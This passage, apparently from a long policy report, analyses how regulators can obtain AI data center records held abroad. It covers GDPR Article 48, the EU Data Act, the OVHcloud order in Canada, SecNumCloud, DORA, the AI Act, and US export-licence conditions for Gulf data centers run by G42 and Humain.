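Some customers encrypt their data and keep the keys, so an operator that receives a warrant can hand over only encrypted files. The CLOUD Act does not change this, because its agreements may not require companies to decrypt data or prevent governments from ordering decryption under their own laws. Daskal reports that Britain nevertheless used its agreement to support a decryption order against Apple.

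If a customer held its own encryption keys, the operator could still read the logs it writes itself, and the regulator could use them to estimate how much computing the customer used.

If the regulator wanted to read the content, it would have to ask the customer. Prosecutors often start with the customer too. Under a 2017 Justice Department policy, they should seek a business's data from the business rather than its cloud provider, unless doing so would compromise the investigation. A customer renting chips for an undisclosed third party would be an obvious case for that exception, but without the encryption keys, the operator would have nothing readable to give prosecutors.

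## European limits on foreign access, and Europe's own access abroad, 2018 to 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in May 2018, two months after the CLOUD Act became law. Article 48 of the GDPR deals with foreign orders for personal data, and the EU added a similar rule for other data in 2025. An operator sending logs home from the French site would have to consider both rules and the French blocking statute. European regulators also want records held outside Europe, and have obtained some by setting conditions for selling in the European market.

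### Personal data and Article 48

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, European courts and authorities may recognize or enforce a foreign order to disclose personal data only if the order is based on an international agreement with the EU or one of its members, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. This rule covers orders from administrative authorities as well as courts, so it would apply to a licensing regulator. But the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad still apply, so an operator can still look for a lawful way to comply when there is no such agreement.

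Article 48 covers an operator's own logs as well as data it holds for customers, but only where the records relate to an identifiable person. That includes login records, and scheduler logs that list jobs by user if the operator can match each user to a name, but not chip inventories. Replacing the names with codes might take the records outside Article 48. In September 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient who cannot work out whom they describe. A regulator would have trouble relying on that ruling if it could order the operator to reveal the names.

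The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained Article 48 of the GDPR in its *Guidelines 02/2024* (2025). A company needs a legal basis for using the data and a separate ground for sending them out of the EU. A foreign authority's request provides neither, according to Hunton's *Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities*. An international agreement can provide both. The EDPB accepts that a company without a suitable agreement to rely on may use other grounds in exceptional circumstances, case by case.

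A US license condition is not a "legal obligation" under the GDPR, which counts only obligations under EU or member state law. To have a legal basis for sharing logs, the operator would probably have to claim a legitimate interest in keeping its license and show that this outweighs the interests of the people in the logs. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that a private company cannot normally claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with the police when the sharing is unrelated to its business. An operator could respond that it cannot do business without a license. No European court appears to have ruled on that argument.

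The operator would then need a legal ground for the transfer. The main grounds suit a single order much better than a permanent copy in the United States.

| Ground for transfer | The 90-day order | A standing copy in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| EU-US Data Privacy Framework | Covers sending logs to a headquarters that has joined, but not directly to the regulator | Covers a headquarters that has joined |
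| Standard contractual clauses | Cover sending logs to headquarters, which must challenge demands it has reason to think unlawful | Same |
| Explicit consent | Possible for some customers, doubtful for employees | Unreliable, since people can withdraw it |
| Legal claims | Probably available, since it extends to regulatory proceedings | Not available, since transfers must be occasional |
| Public interest | Only if EU or French law recognizes the interest | Same |
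| Compelling legitimate interests | A last resort; the operator must tell the privacy regulator and the people concerned | Not available for repeated transfers |
| Arrangement between public authorities | Available if a French authority collects and sends the logs | Available if the arrangement provides for it |

The Data Privacy Framework is the most convenient legal ground for sending personal data from Europe to the United States. Since July 2023 it has let European companies send personal data to American companies that promise to follow its privacy principles, which make an exception for disclosures required by a court order or government regulation. The framework may not last, since the EU's Court of Justice struck down both of its predecessors. In September 2025 the EU's lower court, the General Court, rejected a challenge to the framework by the French legislator Philippe Latombe,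 who appealed.

An operator might try to avoid Article 48 by having its American parent receive the order and ask the French subsidiary for the logs. The EDPB added details about this case to its final guidelines. Sending the logs to the parent is still a transfer, so the subsidiary still needs a legal basis and a ground for the transfer. The operator would be in a better position if the parent already held the logs for billing or security, because it could justify that earlier transfer without mentioning the regulator.

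Operators have much more to fear from the GDPR than from the French blocking statute. The maximum fine for an unlawful transfer is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, against €90,000 under the blocking statute. European authorities also enforce the GDPR, and in 2023 Ireland's privacy regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. That fine punished years of routine transfers, and a single answer to a foreign regulator would be a far smaller violation. Even so, a US court following *Aérospatiale* and asking how seriously Europe takes its own law would find more evidence for the GDPR than for the blocking statute.

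### Non-personal data and Article 32

The Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, sets similar limits for non-personal data. Article 32 requires cloud companies and others that provide computing on demand to take measures to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if access would conflict with EU or national law. As under the GDPR, a foreign order is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement.

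If no agreement exists and obeying the order would risk breaking EU or national law, the company may hand over data only when the foreign legal system meets three conditions:

1. It requires the order to give reasons, to be proportionate, and to be specific, for instance by showing a link to particular suspects or violations.
2. A court there can review the company's objection.
3. That court has the power to take account of interests that European law protects.

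An American order for 90 days of logs about one suspected customer could probably pass because it names a suspected violation, a US court can review it, and the court can weigh French interests through comity analysis. An order to upload all logs every week would probably fail the first condition because it has no link to any suspect.

The company can ask a national authority whether an order meets the conditions, and may refuse the order if it gets no reply within a month, which is longer than the operator's 14-day deadline. It must also tell the customer about the request before complying, unless the request serves law enforcement and secrecy is needed to make it effective. In the example, the notice could warn the customer who was renting chips for an undisclosed third party, so a licensing regulator would want to establish early that its investigation counts as law enforcement.

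It is less clear whether Article 32 covers an operator's own logs. The Data Act applies this chapter to "any non-personal data held in the Union" by providers of data processing services, which, read literally, includes scheduler logs and even power readings. But the duty to notify refers to a customer and "its data", and lawmakers were mainly worried about foreign governments reading European companies' trade secrets, so a court could limit the article to customer content. A cautious operator would assume that job-level logs are covered and would worry less about chip inventories. The article would not apply to an AI developer that runs only its own models on its own machines, because it provides no such service.

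### Canada's order against OVHcloud

A French company has already faced a foreign order for customer records that conflicted with French law. OVHcloud, based in Roubaix, is one of Europe's largest cloud providers and advertises protection from foreign governments. On April 19, 2024, a court in Ontario ordered the French parent and its Canadian subsidiary to give the Royal Canadian Mounted Police subscriber information and metadata linked to four network addresses. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The police sought much the same records as a licensing regulator would, since they did not ask for the content of any communications.

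heise online's *Canadian Court* used court documents to reconstruct what followed. SISSE, the French office that advises companies on the blocking statute, wrote in May 2024 and January 2025 that giving the data directly to the Canadian police would be illegal. In February 2025 the French justice ministry promised to speed up a request through official channels. OVHcloud had already secured the data so that nobody could delete them in the meantime. The Canadian police and prosecutors still insisted on getting the data directly.

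Judge Heather Perkins-McVey ruled for the police on September 25, 2025. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), by a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands, describes her reasoning. The judge found that the French parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada because the group ran data centers there and presented itself online as a single global business. She found that the subsidiary had possession or control of the records, partly because it had helped police with a German network address before. She accepted that the French blocking statute applied but gave it little weight because France rarely enforces it and the company faced no "real risk" of prosecution. She considered the treaty optional and found that the national security interest outweighed comity.

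The lawyer thinks she was wrong on nearly every point. The leading Canadian case on virtual presence involved Craigslist, which had told the police it would obey a Canadian order, while OVHcloud's parent rejected Canadian jurisdiction from the start. Passing on a request to its parent does not give a subsidiary control of the parent's files, and if courts treat such help as proof of control, subsidiaries will stop helping. The lawyer also objects to ignoring a law on the grounds that prosecutors seldom use it, particularly when France had offered the same data through a treaty.

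The argument about control is the most persuasive. US courts also hesitate to find that a subsidiary controls its parent's records, and a parent's past favors are weak evidence that the subsidiary has a right to demand them. The argument about enforcement is weaker, at least for a US court, because the Supreme Court told judges in *Aérospatiale* to look at how a blocking statute works in practice. The 2022 reform was meant to make foreign judges take the French law more seriously, but in this case SISSE gave a clear opinion twice without changing the result.

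Ontario courts have been more willing to respect European law when they could do so without losing relevant evidence. In a 2024 lawsuit, the province's Divisional Court let BMW's German parent black out irrelevant personal data in documents because of the GDPR, according to Fasken's *International Comity Prevails* (2024), written by BMW's lawyers. In the OVHcloud case, the police wanted the personal data itself. A regulator that first asks for logs without names would be closer to the BMW case.

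OVHcloud had until October 27, 2025 to comply. It asked the Ontario Superior Court to review the ruling and to suspend the order in the meantime. On July 31, 2026, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with obstruction of justice and failing to comply with the order. It plans to fight the charges and argues that each subsidiary is legally independent, so the law of the country where the data are stored should apply. The company did not report how the Superior Court review ended.

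By then 27 months had passed since the original order. OVHcloud maintains that France would have processed a treaty request within weeks. That may be optimistic, and France made its offer only after the dispute began, but the direct order was clearly not as quick as the police had hoped. A licensing regulator might have no treaty to rely on, but unlike the Canadian police, it could settle the question of jurisdiction in the license.

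Canadian police may soon have another way to request data from foreign companies. Bill C-22 would let courts authorize them to request subscriber information directly from foreign companies that offer communications services to the public, according to Geist, a Canadian law professor who expects the bill to weaken privacy safeguards.

### Microsoft before the French Senate

American cloud companies face the same conflict in reverse. On June 10, 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector, testified before a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked for a guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without France's explicit agreement. Carniaux, who was under oath, could not give one, PPC Land reported, though he added that this had never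 happened. The witnesses described how Microsoft examines and contests demands, but ActuIA quotes them as conceding that if the law compels the company, "we provide the data".

French politicians now had the admission from Microsoft itself, under oath, though none of this was legally new. The subject came up again on May 13, 2026, when a French National Assembly inquiry into digital dependence questioned representatives of the large American technology companies, including the president of Microsoft France. Latombe, the legislator challenging the Data Privacy Framework, chaired the inquiry.

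The testimony is mildly encouraging for a US licensing regulator because it suggests that a large American operator would not treat storage in France as a reason to defy a valid US order.

### SecNumCloud and the draft Cloud and AI Development Act

If American companies cannot refuse US orders, a government that wants to keep its data from US authorities has to choose a non-American company. France relies on SecNumCloud, a certification that its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, gives to cloud services for three years, with annual audits. Since 2024, French law has required state bodies that use commercial clouds to protect especially sensitive data from unauthorized access by non-European governments, and SecNumCloud is the usual way to show compliance.

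Version 3.2 of the SecNumCloud rules, published in 2022, requires a provider to have its headquarters in the EU. No single non-EU company may own more than 24% of the provider, and non-EU companies together may own no more than 39%. The provider must keep customers' data in the EU and must also store and process its own technical data there. The rules expressly include infrastructure logs in that technical data, so SecNumCloud covers an operator's own logs more clearly than either Article 48 or Article 32.

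| | Data held for customers | The operator's own logs |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 48 | Personal data only | Personal data only, such as logins and jobs listed by user |
| Data Act Article 32 | Non-personal data | Probably, on the literal wording; a court could disagree |
| SecNumCloud | All of it must stay in the EU | Infrastructure logs must stay in the EU |

A certified provider could not keep a current copy of those logs in the United States. SecNumCloud therefore works like an exclusive localization law for that provider, although certification is voluntary. The ownership limits prevent American companies from qualifying on their own, so some supply their technology to a European company that runs the service. S3NS, which the French defense company Thales controls, offers Google's cloud technology this way and won its certification in December 2025. If the French site were set up like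 this, the American company would probably be a supplier rather than the operator, and a US license would have to bind it in that role.

The European Commission wants sovereignty criteria for the whole EU. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, published on June 3, 2026, would reduce dependence on non-European cloud providers and give public authorities tools to do so when they buy services. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, aims for adoption in the last quarter of 2027. The proposal is meant to keep most of the market open to like-minded partners, according to a Council progress report cited in EconoTimes' *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026).

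The EU's institutions have begun to buy this way. In April 2026, OVHcloud (2026) announced that the Commission had selected its consortium with two other European companies in a tender for sovereign cloud services. The tender is worth up to €180 million over six years, far less than Europeans spend with American providers.

Partner countries may have to limit their own powers to compete for sensitive government contracts in Europe. *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* (Geist, 2026) criticizes the conditions behind a digital deal between Canada and the EU by imagining that Washington had demanded them. In this scenario, Canadian companies could compete for sensitive government contracts if the data centers, data and staff were in the buyer's territory and the staff were its citizens. The Canadian government could not freely access the data there, and its police and security agencies could not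 use powers over cloud companies that conflicted with the other side's rules. Under such a deal, a home regulator could find that its own government had promised not to ask for some of the logs.

### The cable of November 23

The United States responded with a cable to its diplomats, dated November 23, 2026, in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told them to defend the CLOUD Act and to raise the matter with foreign governments by December 19. Reuters reviewed the cable, which the State Department has not published. The cable cites SecNumCloud, the draft Cloud and AI Development Act and debates in Malaysia as signs that American companies are losing business over worries about US access.

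According to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026), the diplomats are to stress that US demands come with safeguards such as Justice Department oversight and judicial review. They are also to say that many other countries have similar rules on data abroad, and that nobody should equate the CLOUD Act with Chinese laws that compel companies to hand over data without due process or appeal. Rubio fears that objections to the Act will become entrenched in binding rules, certification schemes and public tenders. The directive was at least his fourth in a year defending American technology companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back* reported that the State Department had sent out talking points in July against the idea that Washington could use a "kill switch" on American technology.

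The claim that other countries also order companies to hand over data stored abroad is largely right. The OVHcloud order is an example from an ally, and the EU has gone further than European critics of the CLOUD Act usually admit. Under its e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 18, 2026, authorities in one EU country can order many online service providers to produce data for a criminal case, normally within ten days, regardless of where the data are stored. Foreign companies that offer such services in the EU must name someone there to receive the orders. The regulation covers data processing only where storage is a defining part of the service, so a company that only rents out AI chips might not be covered.

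The argument about safeguards is strong for the content of communications, for which US investigators get a warrant, but weaker for basic customer records, which an agency can obtain without first asking a judge.

Europeans who favor these rules can accept much of the American case and still want them. They object that a US court, however fair, would decide what happens to French data, and Microsoft could not promise otherwise. President Trump's threats of tariffs, sanctions and territorial seizures against allies have also made them less willing to rely on American restraint. The United States has its own rules for sensitive data. The Pentagon requires cloud contractors to keep its data in the United States or its territories unless an official authorizes another location.

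The best American reply is that the rules could be too broad. A rule for state secrets or health records is easy to defend, but ownership limits that extend to ordinary public contracts would shut out American companies whether or not the US government wanted the data. How far the EU goes will depend on the final text of the draft Act. The Council has said it wants to keep most of the market open, which suggests that governments see the problem.

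A US license that demanded logs from European sites would make US diplomats' job harder. They have been telling Europeans that US access is narrow and supervised by courts, and the license would create a new kind of access for a regulator that needs no suspicion of a crime. Requiring a copy of the logs in the United States would be even more awkward, because one of Rubio's earlier directives told diplomats to oppose data localization rules abroad.

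### DORA and premises outside the EU

European financial regulators also face a problem with records held abroad, because the banks they supervise rely on other companies' computers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025, lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate technology companies as critical to the financial sector. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including European units of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. One of the authorities becomes each company's "lead overseer" and can demand documents, inspect premises and issue recommendations.

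Under Article 31 of DORA, financial firms may use a critical company based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. For the first companies designated, that period ended around November 2026. The subsidiary gives the overseer a company to deal with in its own jurisdiction. It does not have to hold any particular records, and according to DORA's preamble, the law does not require anyone to store data in the EU.

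Article 36 covers premises outside the EU. The overseer must first try to get what it needs through the subsidiary or at sites in Europe. If that does not work, it may enter foreign premises that the company uses to serve European financial firms, examine records and take copies, provided that:

- the overseer considers the inspection necessary to do its job fully and effectively;
- the inspection relates directly to technology services for financial firms in the EU;
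- the company consents; and
- the overseer has officially notified the host country's relevant authority, which has not objected.

The supervisory authorities are also to conclude arrangements with foreign regulators on how to coordinate inspections and exchange information.

The last two conditions allow either the company or the host government to stop an inspection. The host government already has this veto under international law. The company's veto gives it only limited protection. If the overseer cannot inspect, it bases its decision on the documents it has and takes the lack of an inspection into account in its recommendations. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks suspend their use of the company. A company that ignores a demand for information also risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

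The threat resembles the American one against Chinese auditors, because carrying it out would also hurt the company's customers. DORA also gives regulators access through those customers. When a bank outsources a critical or important function, its contract must give the bank and its regulators the right to inspect the provider and copy relevant documents. A licensing regulator could require the same clause in an operator's agreements with its landlord or joint venture partner.

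The arrangement is too new to judge by results. It was also designed for regular supervision of companies that want European banks as long-term customers, which leaves time to negotiate with a foreign government. A regulator that needed logs within 14 days would do better to order the subsidiary to produce them.

### A representative with a copy

The AI Act instead requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation on each model. Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must also appoint an authorized representative in the EU before putting a model on the market there. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the documentation and keeps a copy in Europe for ten years after the model's release. It must give the documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, when the office makes a reasoned request.

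A representative that believes the developer is breaking the rules must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. This gives the representative some independence, although the developer still chooses and pays it. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless their models pose systemic risk.

The documents form a small domestic mirror that remains in Europe if the developer later withdraws from the market, but they contain a description of the model rather than a copy of the logs. They cover the model's design, its training data, the computing used to train it, the training time and its known or estimated energy use. Regulators could not tell from the file alone if a developer had reported the wrong amount of computing.

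The Commission can check the file under Article 91, which lets it ask the developer for any further information it needs to assess compliance. Scheduler logs from the training run would seem to qualify if the amount of computing were in doubt. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model, either because the information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Neither article lets officials enter a data center. A developer that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

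The duty to appoint a representative took effect on August 2, 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to meet the rules. The Commission's powers to request information, evaluate models and impose fines took effect on August 2, 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers negotiated a postponement of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but it does not change these dates.

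| | DORA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company concerned | Technology company designated as critical to EU finance | Developer of a general-purpose AI model sold in the EU |
| Required presence in the EU | Subsidiary within 12 months | Authorized representative before the model's release |
| Records that must be in the EU | None in particular | Technical documentation, for ten years |
| Inspection of foreign premises | Possible if the company consents and the host country does not object | Not provided for in Articles 91 and 92 |
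| Main pressure on the company | Daily penalties; loss of financial customers | Fines; restriction or withdrawal of the model |

Neither law guarantees European regulators access to records at the site in Abu Dhabi. If a developer rented chips there to train a model and then sold the model in Europe, the Commission could ask the developer about the training run. But the developer might not have the scheduler logs, because they belong to the company that runs the machines, and Article 91 of the AI Act gives the Commission no power over that company unless it also develops the model. DORA would allow an inspection only if the operator were on the list of critical companies and the site served European financial firms. Even then, the inspectors could not enter if the Emirati authorities objected.

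## Gulf data centers under US export rules, 2024 to 2026

The United States has more leverage over the site in Abu Dhabi than the EU does, because it can withhold the chips. Since October 2023, companies have generally needed a US license to send advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Saudi Arabia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can attach conditions to a license, including a duty to report how the chips are used. These conditions are the closest any government has come to a licensing system for AI data centers that imposes duties on overseas records. In July 2026, BIS stopped requiring licenses for the most important buyers in the UAE, which probably ended the conditions for them too.

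### The Data Center Validated End User program

An export license normally covers a particular shipment to a particular buyer. On October 2, 2024, BIS created a faster route that let sellers ship chips to a data center without a license for each order once BIS had vetted it. Before any chips arrived, an applicant had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstances prevented it (Federal Register, 2024). It also had to submit a security plan covering how it would log and monitor activity, how it would investigate and report incidents, and how much computing each intended use required.

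The applicant had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. When deciding on an application, US agencies would also consider whether the host country had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. The rule did not require these assurances to mention records, but giving them would make it more awkward for a government to block disclosure later.

Once approved, a data center would report to BIS every January and July on:

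- its current inventory of chips and other controlled items;
- when the items arrived and who received them;
- how it was using its computing power; and
- its current customers and what each was using.

BIS would also review the underlying records from time to time, and could ask to do so on site.

These reports would have given BIS a chip inventory and a summary of customer usage, but no scheduler or access logs unless a reviewer asked to see them. They could also be months out of date, since a customer who started renting chips on January 1 might not appear in a report until July 15. The rule did not require operators to keep copies of any other records in the United States, so an official who doubted a report would have had to visit the site or ask the operator to send the records.

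BIS expected ten applications. It publishes the names of the companies it approves, and no data center appears to be on the list. The program is good evidence of what US officials thought they could ask for, but it doesn't show that a Gulf operator would have produced its records when asked, because no operator reached that stage.

### The diffusion rule and the return to individual licenses

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended the license requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world and capped how many could go to most countries. As Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains, the rule also split the data center program in two. Companies with headquarters in the United States or a close ally could apply for "universal" status, which would let them deploy up to 7% of their AI computing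 power in any one country outside that group. Companies from most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could apply for "national" status, which covered one country at a time.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It never completed the rescission. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the rule is still part of the federal regulations. The office also found that the instruction not to enforce it is itself a rule under a law that requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress.

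The Commerce Department drafted a tiered replacement for the diffusion rule but withdrew it in March 2026. In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The split version of the data center program therefore remains part of a rule that the government does not enforce. Gulf buyers had to seek individual licenses, and BIS set the terms case by case.

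### Unpublished terms for G42 and Humain

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025 and announced an AI partnership with the UAE. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the partnership's centerpiece, a campus of data centers that will eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers, and the two countries will work together on checking customers' identities. The document quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that American companies would operate the data centers. If those companies also run the schedulers, US courts would very likely find that they control the logs.

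The published text of the agreement, the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is a few paragraphs long. It sets up a working group and refers to "robust US security standards", but it contains nothing about records.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, enough for a data center of about 100 megawatts. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements and promised to monitor compliance continuously, but it did not publish the terms. In January the Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, urged the department to publish them so that other companies would know what to expect. Outsiders cannot tell whether the terms cover scheduler logs, whether they require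 copies to be kept in the United States, or what happens if the host government objects.

G42 has disclosed a little about its side of the arrangement. It runs licensed American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, with access controls, staff screening, and continuous monitoring and logging. In February 2026, it announced plans for a "common operating picture" that would continuously verify where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. It also plans to track computing use with cryptography.

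Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before a House committee. He called it a voluntary pilot and said it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was improperly using G42's clusters in the UAE (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*).

If the system worked that well, a regulator would have much less need to order records from abroad. But after US and Emirati officials met in late March, the State Department described only the Regulated Technology Environment as operational. G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Because a live view shows only current activity, a regulator that learned in June about a suspicious customer in March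 would also need someone to have saved the March data.

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and obtained the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. If that right includes taking copies of G42's records, a US court could find that Microsoft has legal control of the records it covers. A right only to inspect them would be weaker support for such a finding.

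### The rule of July 10, 2026

BIS then moved the UAE into a more favorable group of countries for export control purposes. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the following can receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a license:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42 and its cloud business, Core42; and
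- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

Other companies in the UAE still need a license or a place on the list. The law firm Covington points out that, for the most advanced chips, BIS bases this requirement on the worldwide license requirement left over from the diffusion rule. If the US government finally rescinded that rule, it would have to write a new requirement for the UAE or lose the current one.

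The approval of G42 and Core42 is temporary and ends on April 6, 2027, which is 270 days after July 10, 2026. The date appears in both the introduction to the rule and the regulation itself, but law firms disagree about it. Egan, Leiter and colleagues give April 10, 2027 in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*. Morgan Lewis describes the end date both as 270 days after April 6, 2027, which would be in January 2028, and as 270 days after the rule took effect.

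According to the introduction, the two companies must become U.S. companies by that date or apply for approval again. The regulation is stricter, because it ends their approval automatically on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and it does not mention a change of nationality. G42 would be unwise to restructure without that notice. Morgan Lewis observes that the rule also does not define what it means to become a U.S. company.

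Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. In September, according to TNW, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to create a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision.

### The end of the reporting terms

Under section 750.7(i), a general BIS regulation, license conditions stop binding both the exporter and the foreign buyer that agreed to them once the same items can be exported without a license. If this rule applies to the November 2025 approvals, G42's reporting duties lapsed on July 10, 2026, even for chips it already had. BIS has not publicly confirmed this, but Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) also concludes that G42 can now buy chips without the earlier security conditions.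 The article warns that the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf as a result.

Some of the duties may still apply, because section 750.7(i) ends license conditions but would not end a promise in a separate contract or in an agreement between the two governments. G42 also has a good reason to keep reporting voluntarily, since it needs BIS to extend its approval by April. BIS weighs a company's compliance record when it decides on similar requests, so G42 could hurt its chances by refusing to show its logs this winter.

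That incentive could disappear once G42 has permanent approval. BIS could still remove the company from the list, but doing so would disrupt a campus that American cloud companies also use.

The July rule did not help Humain, which still needs licenses, so the company's reporting terms should still apply. The United States therefore probably has a stronger written claim to reports from a company in Saudi Arabia than from one in the UAE, even though it treats the UAE as the more trusted partner.

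BIS would have had more access to records under the Data Center Validated End User program. Conditions under that program also lapse when the license requirement ends, as BIS's *SNAP-R FAQs* explain for an earlier version of the program. But the 2024 rule kept records of items already shipped open to review afterward. Section 750.7(i) has no such clause. It preserves liability for earlier violations, though an investigator would need evidence to prove them.

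### What exporters must keep under Part 762

Without special terms, BIS has to rely on its general export recordkeeping rules. These rules, in Part 762, cover people under US jurisdiction who take part in an export or other regulated transaction, and anyone in the world whom another export rule requires to keep records.

The required records include contracts, correspondence, financial records and other documents about the transaction. For a shipment of chips to Abu Dhabi, these would show how many chips the buyer ordered, when they left and where they were going.

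Companies must keep the records for five years after the latest of the export, any later transfer they know about, or the end of the transaction. If BIS or another agency asks for a record the rules cover, even informally by phone, the company may not destroy it without that agency's permission.

Part 762 does not require anyone to store records in the United States. A company may keep electronic copies in place of originals if its system preserves the first version unaltered and records every change, including who made it and when.

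The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can ask a person in the United States for records that export rules require them to keep. If the person refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena and have the Commerce Department ask a court to enforce it. A person abroad must also produce these records on request, but the section of the rules on foreign recordkeepers does not provide for a subpoena or court order. That section also sets no deadline and makes no exception for foreign laws that forbid disclosure.

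If a company abroad refuses to give BIS access to its records, BIS can penalize it under other export rules. The most effective penalty is to cut off the company's supply of American technology, but this matters little to a company that already has all the chips it wants.

| | Data center approved under the 2024 rule | Listed buyer in the UAE since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Report every six months | Purchase, shipping and known transfer records |
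| Computing use and customers | Report every six months | No general duty to report |
| Inspection of records | Agreed in advance, including on site | On request, for records the export rules cover |
| Host government | Assurances considered before approval | No assurance about a particular site |
| Copies in the United States | Only the reports | None required |

The change does little to reduce BIS's access to sales and shipping records for chips. The seller is usually an American company that keeps these records itself, so BIS can find out how many chips went to Abu Dhabi without asking anyone there. Those records would not show whether all the chips were still in the building a year later.

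Scheduler logs are much harder to get this way, because running a customer's job on a chip that has already arrived is not normally an export. Customers who rent chips remotely also do not seem to count as "end users", a term the export rules reserve for people who receive the items. The logs might still count as records about a regulated transaction if the customer was, for example, secretly training a model for Chinese military intelligence, but an investigator would often need the logs to find that out.

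The November 2026 rule on remote access may help with this, because if renting chips to a company with a Chinese parent now requires a license, records of who rented them are easier to connect to a regulated transaction. That would help BIS with the undisclosed third party at the Abu Dhabi site if it suspected that the party was a Chinese company. It would help much less if BIS had no idea who the third party was or only wanted to check how much computing a customer had used.

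### What a US corporate status would add

An American operator on the list does not need a license for its Abu Dhabi chips, but BIS can serve its headquarters with a subpoena. Under the Stored Communications Act, BIS could probably use the subpoena to get basic customer records held in Abu Dhabi, but not lists of jobs by customer.

Whether the same would be true of G42 depends on how it becomes a U.S. company.

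| Possible structure | US access to logs in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|
| An American parent company wholly owns the Emirati companies that run the data centers | Strong, since the parent can replace the subsidiaries' directors if they refuse |
| G42 stays an Emirati company, and one American company buys a majority of its shares | Fairly strong, unless the shareholders' agreement limits access to records |
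| G42 stays an Emirati company, and many American investors together own a majority | Weak, since no single investor can demand the logs and G42 itself may be outside US jurisdiction |
| G42 creates an American subsidiary to buy the chips, but runs the data centers from Abu Dhabi | Weak, since a subsidiary cannot order its parent to produce records |

The promise that American investors will own most of G42 would fit both the second and third structures. A regulator who wants records would care less about the ownership percentage than about which company employs the people who run the scheduler and who has a right to the logs. BIS could specify both in the notice extending G42's approval.

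American status would make G42 easier to subpoena, but it could make voluntary reporting harder. The Stored Communications Act's ban on giving customer records to US agencies probably does not cover an Emirati company's dealings in the UAE. An American provider, however, might need its customers' consent to send BIS the kind of customer list that the 2024 rule required.

### Permission under Emirati law

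An operator that receives a US demand for records also needs to know whether Emirati law allows it to comply. The UAE does not appear to have a general blocking statute like France's, so an operator can send chip inventories and power readings to the United States without looking for an approved channel, unless a contract or security rule forbids it.

Personal data in the logs fall under the UAE's federal data protection law, in force since January 2022. It allows transfers to countries with adequate protection, and otherwise on grounds such as consent, the performance of a contract or international judicial cooperation. It has no obvious counterpart to Article 48 of the GDPR, which covers orders from foreign courts and authorities. However, companies do not have to comply with the law until six months after the government issues implementing regulations, which it does not appear to have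 done.

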